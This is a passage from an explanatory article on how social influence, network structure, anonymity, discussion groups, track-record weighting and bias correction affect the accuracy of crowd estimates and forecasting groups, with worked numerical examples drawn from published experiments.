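| Star, all questions | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Star, central estimate on the truth's side of the mean | down 43% | down 48% |
| Star, central estimate on the other side | up 19% | up 32% |
| Control groups | no significant change | no significant change |

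In the decentralised networks, the average error of the mean estimate fell from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first estimates, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. Individuals improved more, with an average error 23 per cent lower after two revisions. People may improve just by thinking again, but individual error in the control groups fell by only 3 per cent.

The spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent in the decentralised networks and 42 per cent in the star networks, so both lost about two-thirds of their diversity. Yet only the decentralised networks improved reliably, which is good evidence that a loss of diversity doesn't determine what happens to the average.

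In the star networks, the gap between the central person's first estimate and the group's mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the change in the mean. A poor central estimate can still make the group more accurate. If the mean is 90 and the truth is 100, a central person who guesses 120 is twice as far off as the mean but pulls it in the right direction. With the half-weight from the example above, the mean would end at about 105. A central guess of 150 would move it to about 120, further from the truth than where it started.

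The median's improvement in decentralised networks is partly due to skewed estimates. The mean was on the same side of the median as the truth in 21 of the 24 group answers to counting questions, but in only 18 of the 35 answers to percentage questions. In those cases, people who merely converged on the mean would have improved the median. Convergence alone can't explain why the mean improved too, because that requires people to move by different amounts.

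### Firmness and accuracy

Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41). Much of this correlation could exist because someone far from the truth is usually also far from what their contacts say, and so has further to move. Among people equally far from their contacts' average, those with larger errors still revised more, but the correlation fell to 0.25.

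In decentralised networks, groups in which this link was stronger also improved more. Across the 59 group answers, the correlation between the strength of the link and the improvement in the mean was 0.71. There was no significant relation in the star networks. These results fit the model well, but they don't prove that firmness caused the gain, because the researchers could randomly assign people to networks but could not assign how firm they were.

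Something similar seems to have happened in the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, where collective error did not fall significantly. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) reanalysed the Zurich estimates in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* and found that students who were closer to the truth revised less. Becker and colleagues argue, from simulations based on the same data, that groups of twelve were too small to show the resulting gain in accuracy. Madirolas and de Polavieja treat resistance to influence as a sign of knowledge, so they base the collective estimate on the people who barely revise after seeing others' estimates.

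That works only if people who hold firmly to their answers tend to be right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* studied people who repeatedly shared their opinions on factual questions. Most of the learning came from people who had been undecided, and sharing failed when people were confident in a wrong answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2017 experiment, suggests that yes-or-no questions are especially risky, because on those confidence seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is already right. A network that reduces errors on numerical questions may therefore increase them on yes-or-no questions. In 2018 Becker could find no experiment that had tested this with a simple exchange of answers.

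### Hidden right answers

In an experiment in France and Japan, Jayles and colleagues varied the quality of the information people saw by changing the number of hidden artificial participants who always gave the right answer. Each sequence had 20 real participants and 0, 5, 15 or 80 artificial ones (0, 20, 43 or 80 per cent of the total). The main analysis covers 29 questions and 5,394 pairs of first and revised estimates from France.

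The researchers measured, in orders of magnitude, how far the group's median was from the truth and how far a typical individual was from it. These two errors can differ greatly. If the truth is 1,000 and three people guess 10, 1,000 and 100,000, the median is exactly right, but the typical person is out by a factor of 100. If all three then moved to 1,000, the typical person's error would fall to zero while the median stayed the same.

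People's estimates clustered more closely around the truth after they saw others' answers, and the effect was stronger in sequences with more hidden correct answers. Jayles and colleagues attribute most of the change in the pooled results to those correct answers. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people make some use of good information without knowing that it is good, and is weaker evidence that a group can improve by itself.

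People also made limited use of the information. Suppose the truth is a million, and the last three estimates are 10,000, 10,000 and a hidden right answer. Their geometric mean is about 46,000. Someone who first guessed 10,000 and moves 34 per cent of the way towards that mean on a logarithmic scale, the typical amount, ends up at about 17,000, which is still about 60 times too low. Later participants then see somewhat better numbers, so the gains build up along the sequence.

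People tend to underestimate large quantities and to move only part of the way towards the information they are shown, so the model fitted to the data predicts that a moderate amount of incorrect information can make a group more accurate. Suppose the truth is 1,000 and people move 34 per cent of the way on a logarithmic scale. Someone whose estimate is 100 moves to about 220 after seeing the right answer, but to about 480 after seeing 10,000. Someone who already had the right answer would be drawn away from it, to about 2,200, by seeing 10,000. Whoever supplies the false number therefore has to know which way the crowd leans and by roughly how much, which usually means already having a fair idea of the answer.

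### The shape of the first estimates

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, disagree, arguing that a centralised group can be more accurate than a decentralised one if some of the first estimates are extreme.

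The model starts with the plain mean of the first estimates and gives one randomly chosen person extra weight. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 90, and a tenth guesses 1,100. The mean is 191, which is 91 too high. Now suppose one person's estimate gets a third of the weight and the mean gets the rest. Nine times out of ten, that person is someone who guessed 90, which reduces the effect of the 1,100 guess and lowers the group's estimate to about 157.

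Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how one scores the result. Almaatouq and colleagues ask how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth than the plain mean, and in this example it is closer 90 per cent of the time. But when the wild guesser is in the centre, the estimate jumps to 494. Averaged over all ten possible centres, the squared error is about 18,500, against 8,300 for the plain mean. Giving extra weight to a randomly chosen person always raises the expected collective error, by the square of the extra weight times the crowd's diversity. A group that can tolerate a rare large error might still prefer the centralised version. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of score matters and depends on the application.

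In their simulations with log-normal estimates, a centralised group does better when the estimates are widely scattered or too high, and a decentralised group does better when they are tightly grouped and too low. This is because most people in a log-normal crowd give estimates below its mean, so a randomly chosen central person usually pulls the mean down, which helps if the mean is too high and hurts if it is too low.

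Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four published experiments in which 2,885 participants in 99 groups produced 687 group estimates on 54 questions. For each question they calculated a score, R, from 0 to 1. R is high when a log-normal curve fits the first estimates better than a bell curve does, which means that the estimates have a long tail to the right. Groups were more likely to improve after social influence on questions with a high R (p < 0.001). The final group estimate had a lower error under decentralised influence when R was below 0.5, and under centralised influence when R was above 0.5. Most of the questions had a high R.

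One assumption weakens the second finding. Almaatouq and colleagues treat the plain average of the first estimates as the fully decentralised case, and assume that contact between people can only centralise influence. But contact also lets people abandon absurd guesses. Someone who has guessed 1,100 and then sees nine guesses of 90 will probably lower their estimate a lot, which improves the mean without anybody being in the centre. Lopsided first estimates do seem to make social influence more useful, but it is less clear that the benefit comes from concentrating influence.

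In Mavrodiev and colleagues' model of the Zurich experiment, the first estimates also determine whether social influence makes the crowd more accurate. People see the arithmetic mean of the estimates, and the crowd's geometric mean drifts up towards it. This improves accuracy if the geometric mean starts well below the truth and reduces it if the geometric mean starts above the truth.

Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, solved the same model with algebra instead of simulation. In the long run, a fixed fraction of the original diversity remains. That fraction is a quarter if people are pulled equally strongly towards the group and towards their own first estimate. They conclude that influence improves the result only if the crowd's initial error is large, and that in most cases it does harm.

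That threshold depends on how scattered the estimates are. With the spread in the simulations (a variance of 0.72 in the logarithms), the arithmetic mean of a large log-normal crowd is about 43 per cent above its geometric mean. Complete convergence would raise the geometric mean by that much, so it would end up closer to the truth only if it had started more than about 16 per cent too low.

However, "in most cases" refers to possible starting points, and real crowds do not start at random ones. On the six Zurich questions, the geometric mean was 12 to 55 per cent too low, so most of those groups had room to benefit. There would also be no drift if each group saw its geometric mean instead and everyone moved towards it by the same share on a logarithmic scale.

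### Talking and exchanging numbers

In the experiments by Becker and colleagues and by Jayles and colleagues, people saw only numbers. Whether conversation works better is disputed. Becker's thesis describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion improved estimates and written feedback did not, but more recent studies have found that written feedback does help.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, propose that discussion turns any group into something like a star network, because some people talk more or argue better even when everyone can hear everyone. They expect the effect on accuracy to depend on how many people are on the same side of the mean as the truth. If four people guess 50, 60, 70 and 220, their mean is 100. If the truth is 80, three of the four are on its side, so a dominant speaker picked at random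 will probably pull the group in the right direction. If the truth is 130, only one is, so the speaker will probably pull the group in the wrong direction.

The researchers recruited 4,000 people for 200 groups of 20, and each group answered one question. Half of the groups discussed their question for three minutes in a chat room. Members of the other groups saw everyone's estimates and the average, and could revise their own estimates four times over about the same period. The researchers had tested the questions beforehand to find a mix in which the majority was on the same side as the truth about half the time.

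| | Groups whose mean improved after discussion | Groups whose mean improved after exchanging numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, new experiment | 54% | 45% |
| All questions, earlier experiments | 55% | 61% |
| Majority on the truth's side, new experiment | 69% | about the same as on other questions |
| Majority on the other side, new experiment | 40% | about the same as on other questions |

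Neither 54 nor 45 per cent is distinguishable from chance in a hundred groups. The split by majority is much clearer for discussion, and it also appeared in the earlier data (66 against 36 per cent). Groups also improved more often when their most talkative member had started on the same side of the mean as the truth. Talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones, so discussion gave extra weight to people more or less at random.

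The case for choosing one format over the other on a given question is weaker. In the new experiment, discussion did better than exchanging numbers when the majority was on the truth's side, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Exchanging numbers had no clear advantage when the majority was on the other side (p = 0.82). A group also doesn't know which side of its mean the truth is on, so it would have to judge from similar past questions.

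The 45 per cent figure matters more for the debate about social influence. It comes from an experiment that was larger than the 2017 one and planned in advance, and that found no general gain from exchanging estimates. Groups improved when their more accurate members held more firmly to their estimates and got worse when the less accurate members did, as the DeGroot model implies. But the tendency for accurate people to be firmer, found in 2017, did not reliably recur.

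### Do better judges hold firm or give way?

Social influence makes decentralised networks more accurate only if accurate people revise their estimates less than inaccurate ones. This can happen despite equality bias. In the pair experiments by Mahmoodi and colleagues, the better judges gave way more often than was best for the pair, but still less often than the worse judges. The better judges followed their partner in just over 40 per cent of disagreements, and the worse judges in about 50 per cent.

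Even a gap that small shifts a crowd's mean in the right direction. The three people who guess 70, 90 and 110 when the truth is 100 have a mean of 90. If the person at 70 moves 50 per cent of the way to the mean and the person at 110 moves 40 per cent, the estimates become 80, 90 and 102. Their mean is 90.7, so the crowd's error shrinks from 10 to 9.3, or by 7 per cent. If the two had moved 70 and 20 per cent, the mean would have been 93.3 and the error a third smaller than it was originally. A weak response to competence can be seen as a bias because it falls short of the ideal, but it still makes the crowd more accurate than no response would.

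The two kinds of experiment also measure different things:

| | Pair experiments | Decentralised networks |
|---|---|---|
| The better judge is whoever | scored higher over a whole session | came closer on that question |
| People saw | one partner's answer and confidence | the average of four contacts' estimates |
| People could | pick one of two answers | move any distance |
| The others were | a partner in the same room | anonymous people online |

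The first row probably matters most. Someone who knows how many calories are in a burger will hold firm on that question, whatever their general skill. That confidence doesn't depend on their opinion of anyone else, and the model behind the pair results accounts for it separately. Equality bias is the remaining failure to allow for who is usually right. People in a crowd could easily stand by the answers they are sure of and also ignore each other's track records.

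The last row may matter too. If better judges give way to avoid offending a partner or being left out, they have less reason to give way to an anonymous average. That would partly explain why the networks improved, and a committee of colleagues might not improve in the same way.

These explanations fit the evidence but are untested, because no experiment has measured both effects in the same people. To test them, an experiment could ask each participant perhaps a hundred numerical questions of one kind and let them revise their answers after seeing others' estimates. Half of the questions would be used to measure each person's competence, and the other half to measure how far they revise their estimates. Pilgrim and Becker split questions in a similar way to rank people by skill, and found that more and less skilled people were about equally likely to improve after contact with others. In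 the 2017 networks, though, each person answered only four or five questions, too few to measure competence well.

The researchers could then see whether a person's firmness depends on their general competence, their accuracy on the question at hand, or their confidence, after allowing for their distance from what they saw. If it depends only on accuracy and confidence, equality bias and the network gain are both real and don't conflict. If competent people hold about as firm as they should, equality bias may occur only in pairs who have to choose between two answers.

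An experiment should show half of the participants an anonymous average and the other half the estimate of a partner in the room, since politeness can only affect the second group. Some people in each half should also see everyone's running scores. If people stick to their estimates only because they feel sure, seeing the scores will make little difference, as it did for the pairs in Iran. The crowd's gain would then depend on how well people judge their own knowledge on each question, which could explain why the same exchange of numbers helped in 2017 and not in the later experiment.

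## How can a forecasting group keep its judgements independent?

Exchanging estimates can make a crowd more or less accurate, and a group rarely knows beforehand which. Many forecasting groups therefore record each person's forecast before showing them anyone else's. This stops members from copying each other, but they may still make the same mistakes because they read the same news, and better forecasters get no extra weight. Forecasting groups can also hold small, separate discussions, weight members' forecasts by track record, or correct the final forecast for a known bias.

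### Private estimates first

When people forecast in turn and can see the average so far, the earliest get too much weight. Suppose ten equally good forecasters each move 39 per cent of the way towards the average of everyone before them, which is typical in studies of advice. The first person's opinion ends up with 27 per cent of the weight in the group's average, and the last person's with 6 per cent. If the errors in their own opinions are independent, the effective crowd size falls from 10 to about 7.3. With a hundred forecasters, the first still has nearly 7 per cent of the weight, about seven times an equal share.

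The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, protects a panel against early copying. Experts send their estimates to a coordinator, who returns a summary without names, and the experts then revise over several rounds. According to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), anonymity is meant to stop dominant members from steering the rest. It should also weaken some of the proposed social causes of equality bias, since nobody knows whom they are overruling. But experts also can't tell which answers came from the best-informed members, so the method does nothing to help them weight the answers better.

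Agreement in the last round of a Delphi study is weak evidence that the panel is right, because members have spent the earlier rounds moving towards each other. The guide *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a study in which 20 security practitioners converged over three rounds on countermeasures against social engineering (attacks that trick people into giving access). It advises researchers to claim only that the experts agreed. The rounds also take time, and in some studies more than 90 per cent of participants dropped out. If dissenters are more likely to leave, the remaining members will seem to agree more than the original panel did.

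A variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps more of the disagreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version in which experts make private estimates with written reasons, discuss where they disagree, and then each make a second private estimate. Nobody has to agree or change their mind, and the coordinator takes the median. A group that keeps both sets of estimates can also check later which was more accurate.

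The feedback people see between rounds affects how far they revise their estimates. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) reports an experiment in which 216 people answered 42 estimation questions twice. Between the two answers, participants saw the estimates of up to eleven others, either as a list or as a single geometric mean. Those shown the mean shifted further towards the others' estimates, especially when it summarised more people, but accuracy improved by similar amounts in both formats. A coordinator can therefore preserve more diversity by showing the list, with little loss of individual accuracy.

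*Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives every role to AI agents, including the coordinator's. This prevents dropout and lets researchers rerun a panel with one thing changed. But every panellist is the same model with a different persona, so the panellists probably share that model's bias, and a private first round may do very little to keep their judgements independent.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast for a time

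Public forecasting sites can't easily work in rounds, because people arrive over weeks or months. Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people give probabilities for future events, instead hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens. Metaculus says this keeps the first few predictions from having too much weight and biasing later ones.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives another reason. The crowd's median forecast is better than most forecasters, so people could earn decent scores by copying it. Copies add no information but make the median harder to move. Suppose five people give probabilities of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70 per cent, so the median is 40. If three newcomers with fresh evidence then say 70, the median rises to 65. If three copiers had entered 40 before the newcomers arrived, the median would have stayed at 40. Metaculus counts recent predictions more heavily, which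 weakens this effect without removing it.

Scoring rules also discourage forecasters from waiting for the crowd's forecast. Coverage is the share of a question's life during which a forecaster had a prediction standing. On some questions, the period when the crowd's forecast is hidden counts for half or all of coverage. Where it counts for half, someone who waits until the forecast appears can't get more than half the coverage. Metaculus also uses "spot" scores, which are usually based only on the prediction a person holds when the crowd's forecast appears.

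While the crowd forecast is hidden, the public can't use it and forecasters can't learn from each other's numbers. Hiding it also does nothing to solve the shared-information problem.

### The Estimize experiments

The best evidence that hiding forecasts helps comes from Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements, using the site's records of whether each user had looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. Users who had looked put less weight on their own information and were individually more accurate, but the average forecast was less accurate. Errors in early forecasts were more likely to persist to the end when more of the late forecasters had looked.

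Users who look at others' forecasts may differ from users who don't, so Da and Huang ran experiments with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users. The researchers matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the other forecasts. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the actual earnings for 62 of 103 announcements.

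The 62 wins out of 103 are weaker evidence than Da and Huang suggest. They report a p-value below 0.0001, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02. They also recomputed each average repeatedly, leaving out one user each time, and counted a win as significant if it held in nearly all the recomputed averages. This shows that no single user produced the win, but it does little to rule out luck, because the recomputed averages share almost all their forecasts.

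In the pilot, which covered 13 of the companies, users could revise their forecasts as soon as they had made a blind one, so the researchers could compare the same people before and after. The blind average was better for ten companies, worse for two and tied for one, but the differences were tiny. For Facebook, with 91 users, the blind average missed by 2.27 cents a share and the revised average by 2.36. Over all 13 companies, both missed by an average of 22.9 cents, because the two companies where the revised average was better, mainly Gilead Sciences with a difference of about 3 cents, offset the ten where it was worse.

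Because of these results, Estimize changed its site in November 2015 so that users could not at first see each other's forecasts. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat the average forecast of Wall Street analysts 56.7 per cent of the time before the experiments and 64.1 per cent of the time after the change. Other things may also have changed, including the users' experience, but Da and Huang found an improvement even when they compared announcements with similar numbers of forecasts. The improvement was smallest for announcements with more than 30 forecasts, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

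Hiding forecasts also keeps prominent people from getting more weight than they deserve. The Estimize users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but later forecasters followed them, and the consensus moved with them. Blind forecasting on the site only partly protected against shared error, because the blind page still showed everyone the Wall Street average. The main drawback of blind forecasting is that individuals' own forecasts are a little worse. A site can avoid most of that loss by using the blind forecasts for its consensus and letting people revise their own afterwards.

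### Many small groups

Another design lets people influence each other, but only within small groups that have no contact with one another. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested it on 5,180 people in the audience of a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with a minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

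The main results come from the 280 groups with complete data, a total of 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Answering a second time can't explain this by itself, because averaging people's second answers to the questions they had not discussed reduced the error by less than 3 per cent.

Four groups did much better than the average of 1,400 separate answers. Random errors almost entirely cancel in an average that large, leaving mostly bias, so discussion must have removed some of the bias. Some of that bias may have come from wild guesses, which pull an average in one direction and which taking the median would have dealt with without any discussion. But the groups' answers were also more accurate than the medians of their members' first answers, and than the results of six other simple rules for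 combining them. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants mostly said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five separate answers, and the average of two groups' agreed answers was no better than the average of ten. Discussion brought members of a group closer together but pushed the groups further apart, so the gain appeared only after averaging the agreed answers of at least three groups. The later chat-room experiment by Becker and colleagues is consistent with this. It scored each group's average separately, and only about half the groups improved.

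Dividing forecasters into separate discussion groups addresses both equality bias and social influence. Members of a group can judge one another's reasons instead of just averaging their answers, and Bang and Frith argue that open discussion succeeds because a good argument sways people more than confidence does. Errors in different groups also stay mostly independent. Forecasters can also use the second answers that members give privately after discussion. Averaging five of these, each from a different group, was more accurate than averaging everyone's first answers.

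This method takes people's time and needs at least 15 to 20 participants. The general-knowledge questions also suited discussion, because someone who remembers a fact can often convince the others, whereas nobody yet knows next year's inflation. Still, groups have had similar success with forecasts. In a later experiment with untrained citizens, the average of two group predictions was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones.

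In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) applied the design to AI models during the 2026 football World Cup. They asked small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to predict the winners of the 12 first-round groups and the 32 knockout matches. For each of these 44 events they collected twelve separate forecasts and four from discussions among the three models. The average of the four discussed forecasts was more accurate in 31 events (p = 0.0016).

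The forecasts made after discussion were also about as accurate as prices on Polymarket, a betting market, although the models could not search for news and their training data ended in July 2025 or earlier. This comparison is rough, because 44 events are too few to show a modest difference, and the models' forecasts made without discussion weren't significantly worse than the market either (p = 0.067).

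On two other tasks, counting discs in a jar and reviewing research papers, three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion. Discussion can even lead copies away from the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, set up panels of AI judges in which a minority disagreed with the rest. In panels without diversity, minority judges switched more often when they had started with the right belief than when they had started with the wrong one. In diverse panels, the reverse was true.

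Google's model, the best member of the World Cup panel, was more accurate alone than the panel's pooled discussions. But it had been the least accurate of the three models at reviewing papers and at spotting sabotage by an AI agent, so choosing it for the World Cup would have required knowing its track record in football.

### Track records and contribution weights

A group can use track records to give accurate people more weight. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen instead score each person by how much worse the crowd would have done without them. Suppose again that the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110. Their average is 90, and its squared error is 100.

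| Person left out | Average of the other two | Squared error without them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 80 | 400 | +300 |

The people who guessed 90 and 110 each missed by 10, but the person who guessed 110 contributed much more because that guess offset an error the other two shared. Budescu and Chen average each person's contribution over many past questions, drop people who made the crowd worse, and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. In a test with 1,233 people forecasting nearly 200 current events, this method beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. It therefore addresses both threats, while ordinary accuracy weights mainly address bad weighting.

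Judging how much each member adds to the crowd's accuracy takes a long record of scored questions. A single question provides little evidence, because a person who always guesses high will look valuable whenever the others happen to be low. The record should also use forecasts people made before seeing the crowd's. Otherwise someone who only copies the crowd will look like one of its better members.

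Forecasting skill seems to last long enough to be worth measuring. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Among 990 forecasters, accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next. Some of that correlation probably reflects how consistently people took part, because the score also rewarded answering more questions. Past accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of any single forecast (a correlation of 0.13), since an event correctly given a 10 per cent chance still happens one time in ten.

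Even when some forecasters are consistently better than others, favouring them may not make the crowd much more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and compared the whole set with the top twenty or top ten, ranked by past accuracy and several other measures. Selection often improved the mean, but the plain median of all thirty was harder to beat. For years, Metaculus computed a forecast that weighted users by their records alongside its ordinary crowd forecast. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted forecast had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary one. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024.

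A new group has no track records, but it could score its members' written reasons instead. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check people's reasons for sixty patterns, such as using past frequencies or showing extreme confidence, and the scores had a correlation of 0.55 with forecasters' accuracy. The scores were better at picking out weak forecasters than at finding the best, so a group could use them to leave out the worst forecasts in its first few months, then switch to track records once enough questions have resolved.

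*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and AI models ranked ventures before anyone knew the results. Pooled rankings rarely beat the best single judge and often did worse when they included weak judges. Combining the best human's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the real outcomes, lower than the model's alone. However, the researchers identified the best judges only after the results were in, and a group choosing beforehand might have picked someone else.

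### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project also tested whether forecasters should work together. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that volunteers randomly assigned to online teams were more accurate than volunteers who worked alone. Short training in probability also improved accuracy. After the first year, the project put the top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams, and these improved further.

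The team result is mainly about individual forecasters' scores, which can improve while the average of all forecasts gets worse. Individuals on Estimize also did better when they could see other people's forecasts, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Team members could also exchange news and reasons, as in Buenos Aires, whereas Estimize users mostly saw numbers. The project ran many teams, so one team's mistake didn't have to spread to the others. A group with only enough people for one team gains the exchange of reasons but loses that protection.

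Teams correct poor weighting of members' opinions to the extent that members learn who is reliable, and they can reduce shared error by bringing in facts that only some members know. However, teamwork takes more effort from volunteers and makes members' forecasts more alike. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares team polls with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, using both ordinary and elite forecasters. Small elite crowds were more accurate than larger ordinary ones, but polls and markets were about equally accurate, so whom a group recruits may matter more than how its members submit their forecasts.

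### Correcting a known bias

A group that knows from past questions how far its estimates usually miss can adjust for an error that everyone shares, which sealed forecasts and better weights can't remove. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) did this for the task of guessing how many objects are in a collection, in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*. In experiments with hundreds of people, the mean guess tended to be too high and the median too low. They measured how the bias changed with the true number and used this to build three corrected averages.

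As a simplified example, suppose the median guess was about 500 for past jars of 1,000 sweets and about 4,000 for jars of 10,000. The median is then roughly the true number raised to the power 0.9. If the median guess for a new jar is 2,000, reversing the formula gives about 4,650. The percentage correction grows with the estimate, so adding a fixed percentage to every estimate would be less accurate.

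Kao and colleagues found that their corrected mean stayed accurate whether or not people saw others' estimates. A likely reason is that this influence changed the spread of the estimates much more than their mean.

In *Crowd control* (2021), Jayles, Sire and Kurvers used the same kind of knowledge earlier in the process. They countered people's habit of underestimating large quantities by choosing which of the other estimates each person saw. This improves both individual answers and the average. However, a forecasting group would have to tell its members that it was selecting the estimates they saw, and they might then trust the numbers less.

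Bias correction addresses errors that members share, but it doesn't fix bad weighting. It needs many past questions of the same kind with known answers. A group counting objects or predicting sales may have these, but a group forecasting wars usually doesn't. Without such a record, a group can ask members to guess the average of the others' estimates, as in the pivoting method, and use those guesses to estimate the correction.

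A group that corrects for bias also has to measure that bias again whenever it changes how its members share information, because the old correction may no longer fit. Suppose members' private estimates are usually 20 per cent too low, so the group has learned to multiply its average by 1.25. If it then starts holding discussions, which halve the bias, the same correction will make the answer 12.5 per cent too high, while the uncorrected average would be only 10 per cent too low.
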